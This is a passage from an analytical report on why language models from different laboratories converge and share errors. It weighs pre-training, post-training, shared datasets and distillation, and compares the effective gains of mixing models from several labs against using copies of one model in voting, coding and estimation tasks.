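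### Copies facing the same questions

Difficult questions and wrong answer keys also affect the errors that copies of one model share. So a fair way to measure what models from other laboratories add is to compare their shared errors with those of copies on the same questions. Most of the studies of shared errors did not include copies.

The available evidence suggests that copies of one model share more errors than different models do. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, repeated estimates from one model typically had an error correlation of 0.906, so the model made nearly the same mistake each time. But different models also tended to be wrong in the same direction. In two of the paper's four sets of questions, averaging across 14 or 15 models did not reduce their overall bias at all, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of nearly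 four.

Hossain and colleagues made a related comparison between two versions of one Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, which left them with slightly different weights. The two versions had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This modest gap may disappear among leading models, where pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's three Gemini models.

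### Strengths particular to one laboratory

If each laboratory's models have lasting strengths of their own, a team could benefit from those strengths even when the models share many errors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such strengths by applying principal component analysis to the scores of many models. This method finds the combinations of benchmarks that account for the most variation between models. One combination, which reflects how well a model does across benchmarks in general, accounted for about half the variation.

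A second, much smaller combination separated Anthropic's models from the rest. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The pattern was borderline significant, but Epoch AI thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities.

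General ability dominates benchmark results partly because models have improved over time. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but cautions that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Among models released at about the same time, differences between laboratories could matter more. Total scores also can't show whether models share errors, because two models that each score 80% might miss the same questions or different ones.

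Results on whole research projects are another reason to try models from several laboratories. Song and colleagues had models propose solutions, then try again after seeing results from simulations or other computational tests. No model was best on all eight projects. In a search for metal complexes that respond strongly to electric fields, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the best candidates fastest. When the aim was to balance that response against another property, DeepSeek-R1 found the widest range of good compromises. The older GPT-4o planned synthesis routes best, partly because newer models proposed more invalid molecules.

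These rankings come from a single search strategy and set of prompts, so they may not last. They are also consistent with the models sharing many errors on individual questions. In an example from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026), most of a group of accurate GPT models made the same mistake on a medical question, while a less accurate group from four companies got the answer right. For the chemists, another laboratory's model is most useful if it is strong where their usual model is weak, and they can't learn that from the models' overall scores.

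## Why models from different labs come to resemble one another

Most evidence about why models converge is indirect, because outsiders cannot retrain a leading lab's model with one factor changed. Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the Artificial Hivemind are unclear because the training details are secret. They mention shared data and contamination by machine-written text as possible causes, and leave causal analysis to later work.

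An explanation also has to account for agreement between models, not just repetition within each one. Training that narrows each model's answers to a single one makes two models agree only if both narrow to the same answer, and otherwise makes their answers differ more.

### One world and one right answer

Accurate models agree wherever a question has one right answer. Two such models trained on entirely different documents would still give the same boiling point for water. If this were the main cause of convergence, agreement would be highest on questions with checkable answers, it would rise with accuracy, and the shared answers would be correct. The MIT comparison of scientific models partly fits this pattern, since the more accurate models of familiar materials were also more alike. Laboratories that wanted their models to differ could avoid this kind of convergence only by making them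 give wrong answers.

Models also agree on questions that have no factual answer. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked people and 26 models from six developers to judge what would be legally reasonable for 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models' answers varied less than people's, tended to favour governments and corporations more, and tended to be closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The researchers suggest overlapping web data, similar designs and similar post-training as reasons, but they took these from earlier work and did not test them.

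Convergence on the truth does a research community little harm. A shared habit does more because it leaves workable alternatives unexplored, and a shared mistake can be worse still because the agreement looks like confirmation.

Models can also agree because they make the same sensible guess. Suppose the evidence gives the electrolyte a 60% chance of being the cause of a battery's failure and each of four other mechanisms a 10% chance. Every well-informed model would name the electrolyte first, and none would be making an error. But if ten groups of chemists each tested only their model's first suggestion, they would all miss the real cause 40% of the time. Kitcher argues for this reason that scientists should divide their efforts even when they agree on the odds. The chemists can avoid much of this loss by asking for several hypotheses instead of one, whichever models they use.

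### Overlapping web text

Models from different labs train on many of the same web pages, so they can pick up the same idioms, standard explanations and mistakes. If this contributes to convergence, base models (models that have been pre-trained but not post-trained) should already tend to give the same answers. Models trained on deliberately different text should tend to give different answers.

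Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether a model favours particular metaphors before post-training. They fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples of instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the format "X is a Y", but none concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The fine-tuned model still favoured one image for each topic except hope, where its answers varied more.

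The researchers then tried to change these preferences. In separate training runs, they added one metaphor per topic to the examples and had the model write 100 new metaphors on each topic.

| Image in the added metaphor | Share of new metaphors that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common | 1–12% |
| A food that it had never chosen | The model did not learn it |

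Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, but it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. In a follow-up, they repeated the odd metaphor for time five to seven times, and the model did learn it, even though the repeats made up less than 1% of the training examples. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a metaphor the model already favours but not introduce a new one is therefore too strong.

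Fortier and colleagues also got base models to converge on preferred answers through prompting alone. Together with the fine-tuning results, this is good evidence that some favourites come from pre-training, but it doesn't show which text they come from. In a preliminary analysis, an image's frequency in the pre-training data did not by itself predict whether the model would prefer it. The fine-tuning experiments used only one base model, so they can't show whether other laboratories' base models have the same favourites.

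Overlapping web text could explain why models compare time to a river, but other shared habits don't seem to come from the web. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used simple prompts such as "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%. Elias was about 900 times as common as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. Hamilton and Mimno also searched the training data that the Allen Institute publishes for its OLMo 3 models, and found that these words were rare in its web text, including web fiction.

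A lab that wanted its model to differ could license or commission text that other labs lack. It would probably still need the public web for breadth, so much of the overlap in training data would remain.

### Similar designs and training objectives

The leading labs all use the Transformer and train it to predict the next token. An architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others, so models with the same architecture could make similar mistakes even if they learned from different data. The three causes of convergence that Huh and colleagues propose (many tasks, large capacity and a preference for simplicity) also operate partly through this shared architecture and training objective.

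The clearest evidence that a shared architecture makes models alike comes from models of materials. When the MIT researchers tested these on unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture resembled each other even if their training data differed. The evidence for language models is only correlational. Kim and colleagues found that language models with the same base architecture gave more matching wrong answers, but those models may have other things in common that explain the matches.

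Fortier and colleagues suggest that convergence may arise from the training objective. All of their models learned by next-token prediction, so their study didn't test this. A direct test would train models with different designs or objectives on the same text and compare their answers. Balestriero and LeCun ran a similar comparison on representations and found that the objective changed how closely a text model matched a vision model, but this doesn't show whether the models' answers would also differ.

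This cause would be hard to remove. A laboratory can choose another design, but existing chips and software work best with the Transformer, and a different but weaker model would be of little use to the chemists.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

Post-training on human preferences can turn a slight preference into a dominant answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward r that raters' preferences imply for an answer y to a prompt x as

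r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, which stands in for familiarity. The strength of the bias is α. Preference training seeks a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible solution is

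π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so training raises each answer's base probability to the power γ and rescales the results. This has the same effect as applying a temperature of 1/γ to whole answers instead of tokens.

Suppose a base model chooses among four equally good metaphors for time, and β is 0.1.

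| Metaphor | Base model | After training, α = 0.2 (γ = 3) | After training, α = 0.5 (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 64% | 84% |
| Thief | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| Weaver | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Fire | 10% | 1% | 0.02% |

The raters' bias is mild in both cases. Under the usual model of such choices, they would prefer the river to the thief 51% of the time if α is 0.2 and 54% if it is 0.5.

Whether this makes two laboratories' models more alike depends on their base models. If both start with the probabilities in the table, the chance that they give the same metaphor rises from 30% to 72% when α is 0.5. But if one base model instead gives the thief a probability of 40% and the river 30%, the chance of a match falls from 29% to 25%. Raters' preference for the familiar can therefore increase agreement that pre-training has already produced, but it doesn't create it.

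*Verbalized Sampling* looked for the bias in real ratings, using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Answers to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this preference may not be bias, since equally correct answers can differ in quality and familiar wording may be clearer. The estimates also can't be put into the formula to predict how much a real model's answers will narrow, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

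Comparing base models with their post-trained versions is a more direct test of whether post-training reduces variety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped the answers by meaning.

| Model | Questions where all ten answers fell into one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
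| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 1.0% | 7.87 |

The paper presents these results as confirmation that post-training reduces variety, but only the Qwen rows compare a model with its own base version. Those rows show a large loss of variety. The Llama and Mistral results suggest that the size of the loss depends on the model and the training recipe, so narrow answers are not inevitable.

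Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training makes models' answers less varied. Fortier and colleagues found that repeated answers from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages added little. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but preference training removed it. The data may explain the difference. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning could leave a model's answers less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

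Supervised fine-tuning may make each model's answers more repetitive, while preference training may bring different models' most common answers closer together. Qiu and colleagues studied the same two series and found that preference training brought their answers closer in overall meaning, although some differences in wording and format grew. But both series come from one institute, so this explanation is only a possibility.

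Labs could change post-training more easily than most of the other causes. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training methods that retain rare but good answers or reward novelty and surprise. Labs can also remove a specific habit, such as frequent use of em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3 still used many em dashes, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 used few and Gemini 2.5 Pro used none.

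Restoring a wide range of content is harder. In Zhang and colleagues' creative writing experiments, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), prompts that asked for variety made leading models' teaching materials 28% less similar, but the materials were still 27% more similar than those people wrote. Extra training for variety had uneven effects and often made the results less acceptable.

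Even restoring the base models' full range of outputs might not make models from different labs differ from one another, because that range could be much the same from one lab to the next.

### Shared datasets, suppliers and tests

Labs may use the same public datasets, hire the same data companies or train with similar reward models, which score answers in place of human raters. This could lead their models to favour the same answer even when it is rare on the web.

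The lighthouse stories may be an example. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the post-training data for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, and 3,053 of them contained at least one of 11 words typical of the models' stories, such as "lighthouse" and "Elias". The share of stories containing these words was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference training data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. They think all current models have probably learned from the same preference data, but only the Allen Institute's data can be inspected.

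It is also unclear why so few stories would have so much influence. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories. If so, laboratories with the same concerns could end up with the same harmless story even if their data differed. Researchers could test this by retraining OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories and checking whether it still writes about lighthouses.

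Reward models could have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from six leading reward models. The scores matched the human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A lab that trained against one of these reward models could therefore teach its model to favour one of several equally good answers, even though people would see no reason to prefer it. If two labs used the same reward model, their models would favour the same answer.

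Shared benchmarks may also make models more alike. Laboratories test their models on many of the same questions, and if they keep the versions that score best, an error in an answer key favors the same mistake at each laboratory. Models should then be most alike in the subjects and formats that popular benchmarks cover. Studies of shared errors can't easily test this prediction, because most of them use benchmark questions.

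Laboratories rarely name their data suppliers, so outsiders can't tell how much those suppliers overlap. A laboratory that wanted to differ could recruit its own raters and write its own guidelines, but it would have a harder time ignoring the benchmarks customers use to compare models.

### Machine-written text in new training data

Chatbot answers now appear across the web, and labs also generate training text deliberately, so one company's model can pick up another's phrases and mistakes without anyone intending it. OpenAI says the synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra include text from other developers' models. Some story sources in OLMo 3's post-training data have labels that refer to DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, which suggests those models wrote the answers.

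If machine-written text were a major cause, base models trained on recent web pages would be more alike, and less like people, than those trained before chatbots were common. The evidence for this is thin. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 came close to human style, and suggests this is partly because it was the last model trained without text from earlier language models. But the newer base version of Llama 3.1 came even closer overall. Neither model had the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, which could explain their closeness to human style equally well.

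Machine-written text also complicates the evidence from base models. Llama 3.1's pre-training data may have contained chatbot answers, so a preference in its base version may not come from human writing. Laboratories could reduce this influence by using older text and filtering newer pages, but they can't always recognise machine-written text.

### Distillation between laboratories

Distillation is a more direct way for one laboratory's model to affect another's. A developer trains its own model, the student, on the answers of a strong model, the teacher, which can pass on the teacher's mistakes and habits along with its skills. Hidden traits of the kind seen in subliminal learning pass much less reliably between models with different base models, so distillation doesn't make the student a copy of the teacher.

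In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but describe these campaigns as malicious and as the core of the companies' development strategy.

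Stan (2026) points out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the agencies behind the advisory also dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

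In February, Anthropic had similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through at least 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied such accusations before the September advisory, TechRadar reports.

A Reuters investigation, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July 2026 and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples for training an Alibaba model. They also warned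 that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original innovation.

Sources disagree about how much distillation explains why Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. This dispute is about ability, though, and a student model could learn to program from its teacher without adopting the teacher's approach to open-ended questions.

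If distillation made answers more alike, a student model would resemble its teacher more than it resembles models from laboratories it had not copied. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had high similarity in the Hivemind study, but this isn't good evidence of copying, because Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models tended to be highly similar even to models outside their own family. Distillation by Chinese companies also can't explain why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set their stories in lighthouses. A better test would be to train copies of one base model on answers from different laboratories' models and measure how much more similar each student's answers became to its teacher's.

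A company that wanted its models to differ could stop distilling at any time, although it might then progress more slowly. American laboratories could also make distillation less effective by subtly altering their answers to suspected distillers, as the advisory recommends. Student models would then share fewer errors with their teachers, but they might also make more errors of their own.

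## Problem-solving by several labs' models compared with copies of one

Models from different laboratories share many errors, but copies of one model tend to share more. How much a team gains from using different laboratories' models depends on its size and on how it combines their answers. The effective number of models here means the number of fully independent models that would do as well as the group. It is a better guide to the group's performance than the actual number, since ten models that fail on the same problems do little better than one.

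### How many independent models a group is worth

Suppose n models each estimate a quantity and the group reports their average. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the average combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For N independent models, the variance would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

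effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.5, ten models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 here, no matter how many models are added.

A group with several copies from each of several laboratories needs two correlations. Let w be the correlation between copies of one model and b the correlation between models from different laboratories. With m laboratories and k copies from each, the same reasoning gives

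effective number = m / (w + (1 − w)/k + (m − 1)b)

As the number of copies grows, the middle term disappears and leaves m / (w + (m − 1)b). Suppose for illustration that w is 0.6 and b is 0.4. Any number of copies from one laboratory is then worth at most 1.7 independent models, and any number from five laboratories at most 2.3. Even with unlimited laboratories, the ceiling is 1/b, or 2.5. If the chemists with the failing battery can afford ten calls, they have these options:

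| Ten calls | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 1.6 |
| Five copies from each of two laboratories | 1.9 |
| Two copies from each of five laboratories | 2.1 |
| One model from each of ten laboratories | 2.2 |

Adding a second laboratory produces almost half of the total gain. All of the gain comes from the difference between w and b. If the two were equal, adding models from other laboratories would help no more than adding copies of one model.

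Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured both correlations in open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average correlation was 0.78 between copies of one model and 0.54 between five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers. With these values, unlimited copies of one model are equivalent to 1.3 independent models, and unlimited copies of all five to 1.7.

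Copies that never see one another's answers still have correlated errors, because some questions are harder for the model than others. For a model that is right 70% of the time, w is 1 if it always gets the same 70% of questions right, and 0 if it has a 70% chance on every question. Most of the models in the study had to answer before giving an explanation. In the two that reason first regardless of instructions, the correlation was lower, at 0.66 against 0.81, and 30 copies voting beat a single copy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so using several copies of them may help more than one would expect from the 0.78.

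Studies of other tasks also find small effective numbers. Kohli estimates that nine models used as judges are equivalent to about two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.44. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model to decide how prediction market questions had turned out.

 

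Each model in the prediction-market study was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote of three independent models would have been right about 91% of the time. Voting did worse than that because the models' errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. They often made the same errors because they had all read the same ambiguous or misleading evidence.

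The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate, that one correlation applies to every pair of copies and another to every pair of laboratories, and that the group averages its answers. It measures only how much averaging reduces the random spread of errors, so it leaves out any bias that all members share. It is a rough guide for votes, because groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often most members are wrong on the same question.

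Turkmen and colleagues derive a limit for yes-or-no questions. In their mathematical model, each AI model has a hidden score on every question, partly shared with the others and partly its own, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. If each model errs with probability ε and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, then even the best possible way of combining infinitely many models leaves an error rate of

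Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate, with ρ at 0.5, the floor is about 12%.

Better weighting of the votes recovers little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. On one of Kohli's datasets, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the majority of nine judges was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points below what independent judges of the same ability would achieve. Weighting each judge's vote by its known accuracy added 0.2 points. Across four datasets, no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap.

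### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tested the value of independent work for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's output. The method works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this condition by having 27 student programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

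In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. In both experiments, a program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs.

| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
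| Programmers | 27 students | 69 combinations of agent, model and language |
| Programs that passed the first tests | 27 | 48 |
| Languages | Pascal | Pascal, Python and Rust |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | Significantly more than independence predicts | 429, against 115 expected |
| Main source of shared faults | Geometric calculations | Geometric calculations |

The figure of 115 makes the AI programs look more independent than they were. One very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, and most of the joint failures expected by chance come from its overlaps with the others. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

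Most of these failures came from the same shortcut. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle.

Changing the coding agent, which usually also meant changing the company behind the model, reduced this overlap only slightly. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%).

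Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two members failed. The average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. Much of the fall in the average comes from outvoting one very poor program, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures per million. None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so a user who had known to choose Codex would have gained nothing from voting. Because each combination produced only one program, the experiment cannot show whether mixed groups do better than copies.

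Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, made that comparison. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt and five attempts for each combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then formed groups of three and five and took a majority vote on each remaining test. They measured how much of the possible benefit each group achieved:

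share of the gain = (group's reliability − members' average reliability) / (reliability if failures were independent − members' average reliability)

Reliability here is the chance of passing every test for a problem.

| Group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
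| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models raised the share of the gain from 0.24 to 0.44, while varying the prompt barely changed it. All twelve models benefited more from other models' programs than from further attempts of their own. The calculation treats every test as equally hard, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

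Voting modestly improved reliability, raising the average across all groups of five from 0.88 to 0.91. If failures had been independent, the average would have risen to about 0.95. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS reached 0.98 on its own.

Programs that fail different tests may contain the same mistake. For one problem about connected values on a grid, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 partly correct programs. Most came from the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of examining how the values were arranged.

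### Two different agents against sixteen alike

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* reports a much larger benefit, finding that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. The two agents differ in both model and persona, and the paper also tests each difference separately on seven sets of questions. The last column of the table is an effective number that the researchers calculated from embeddings of the agents' answers to science questions. It is 1 if all the answers are the same.

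| Agents | Number needed to match 16 copies, by vote | By debate | Best voting accuracy at any size | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 16 | 16 | 65.5% | 1.20 |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 12 | 66.0% | 1.35 |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 4 | 71.5% | 1.25 |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 2 | 76.9% | 1.52 |

Using different personas alone made the answers more varied than using different models did, but it raised the best accuracy by only half a point, compared with six points for different models. Differences in what agents write therefore do not reliably show whether their errors cancel. Combining different models with personas worked best, and the paper does not fully explain why personas helped so much more in groups of different models.

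Beating sixteen identical copies is also easier than it sounds, because the figure for copies is an average over the three models the researchers used (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). A team that could identify the best of the three might have beaten that average using only copies of that model.

Error cancellation also cannot explain the result for a two-agent vote. Two voters either agree or tie, so if a coin toss settles ties, the pair's expected accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, regardless of how independent their errors are. The gain must come from something else, such as a stronger model in the pair, a tie-breaking rule that favours that model, or personas that improve each agent's answers. This objection applies only to the vote, because agents in a debate can persuade one another.

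The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models may gain less from a change of prompt. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this with gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Eight copies given the same prompt, with the final answer chosen by majority vote, solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Copies divided equally among four strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, scored 38. Uneven mixtures scored 40, well within the normal variation between runs. One alternative prompt scored 41 at first, then 38 and 34 in repeat runs.

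Copies of one model can also improve their answers through discussion. In experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, letting copies read one another's answers and revise their own raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 34% to about 62%. But adding more copies barely helped, as the gain was 26.5 percentage points with one other copy and 26.6 with 29. Much of the gain probably came from a second chance to think, because the first round required an answer before any explanation.

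### Mixing in weaker models

Different models usually differ in ability as well as in their errors. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the variety gained by using different models is worth the loss in quality. In a mixture of agents, several models each draft an answer and another model combines the drafts. The study compared drafts from six different models with six drafts from the best of them, and the same model combined the drafts in both cases.

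On AlpacaEval 2.0, which scores responses to everyday requests, the mixture had a win rate of 59.1% against a fixed set of reference answers. Using six drafts from the best model instead raised the win rate to 65.7%. The individual models' win rates ranged from 25% to 53%, so most of the mixture's drafts came from much weaker models.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used three models, one strongest in general knowledge, one in programming and one in mathematics. None of the 13 mixtures they tried matched taking all six drafts from the best model for each subject, which requires knowing which model is best for the question. When they had to choose one model for all three subjects, its six drafts averaged 59.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best mixture.

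Variety helped when quality stayed the same. Across more than 70 mixtures and temperature settings, higher average draft quality and greater variety both predicted better results, but quality had the larger effect in all three subjects. After 30 drafts from a Qwen model, adding drafts from a similarly able Llama model raised accuracy on general knowledge by about two points. Adding drafts from a model five points weaker reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

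These results seem to conflict with the claim about two diverse agents partly because the baselines differ. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, a vote among five models from different developers scored 7.8 points above the models' average but 2.5 points below the best model. The average is the fairer baseline for a team that doesn't know which model is best, while the best model is the fairer one for a team that has already tested the models on similar problems.

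The mixed group had a clearer advantage on rough numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for quantities that people normally estimate to the nearest power of ten, and scored each answer by how many powers of ten it was off.

| Group | Average error, in powers of ten |
|---|---|
| One answer from a typical member of the five | 1.95 |
| Five copies of one model, for each of the five models | 1.70–1.91 |
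| One answer from each of the five models | 1.45 |

The mixed group beat five copies of any of its members. On each question, all copies of a model shared a bias, and these biases accounted for about 87% of the squared error across the models tested. Adding copies cannot remove such a bias, but another laboratory's model, even a weaker one, may overestimate where the first underestimates, and the two errors can offset each other. In a vote on a fixed set of options, by contrast, a weaker model's wrong answer never helps the right one.

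An average error of 1.45 still means being off by a factor of about 28. Some of the reference answers were implausible, including one for the number of a person's ancestors. After the researchers removed the most doubtful questions, the average correlation between the models' biases fell from 0.63 to 0.41, so faulty reference answers had made the models look more alike.

### When the right answer loses the vote

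A group of models can vote for a wrong answer even when one of its members has the right one. The gap between oracle accuracy, which is the share of problems that at least one member solves, and the accuracy of the vote shows how often this happens. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* measures this gap for 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measure it for two groups of models on questions from eight subjects. All of the questions have four options, so a model can be right by chance, and the table therefore includes the scores that the same number of random guessers would get.

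| Group | Best single model | Vote | At least one right | At least one of the same number of random guessers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| 7 models, eight subjects | 95.3% | 88.6% | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| 3 small models, eight subjects | 78.8% | 73.7% | 90.3% | 57.8% |

In all three groups, the vote did worse than the best single model. Weaker models can outvote a better one, especially when they choose the same wrong option, as they usually did in the Colombian study.

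The study concludes that the group "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised rule for combining votes can recover it. The oracle figure does not show that the group knows the answer, because 15 random guessers would do equally well by covering every option between them. The figures for seven and three models are more impressive because guessing would not reach them.

Nee and colleagues also tried to improve on a simple vote. They estimated each model's reliability in each subject from questions with known answers, then gave the more reliable models more weight on new questions. For the group of seven, this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 96.2%, closing 68% of the gap between the simple vote and the oracle. Always using the best model would have closed 60% of the gap. The weighted combination was therefore less than a percentage point more accurate than the best model alone, even though the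 seven models' average error correlation was only 0.285 and their effective number was 2.6.

Copies of one model also find more right answers than they select by vote. Eight copies of gpt-oss-120b solved at most 42 of the 50 olympiad problems by vote in any baseline run. Nitarach cites figures from the competition's organisers, according to which at least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 problems, and at least one of 100 on about 49. The answers are numbers, so lucky guesses are unlikely. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of attempts, but some right answers were outvoted by more common wrong ones. With enough attempts and a way to recognise right answers, copies of this model could solve nearly all the problems, leaving few for another laboratory's model to add.

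### When somebody can check the answers

If someone can test each answer, a group of models has to produce the right one only once, whereas in a vote the right answer has to be the most common.

An invented example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose the chemists have two batteries to diagnose and make ten model calls for each, using model A, model B or both. On the first battery, A names the true cause in 40% of its attempts and B in 5%. On the second, the figures are reversed, so the models have the same average accuracy. All the wrong answers blame the electrolyte, and a coin toss settles any tie.

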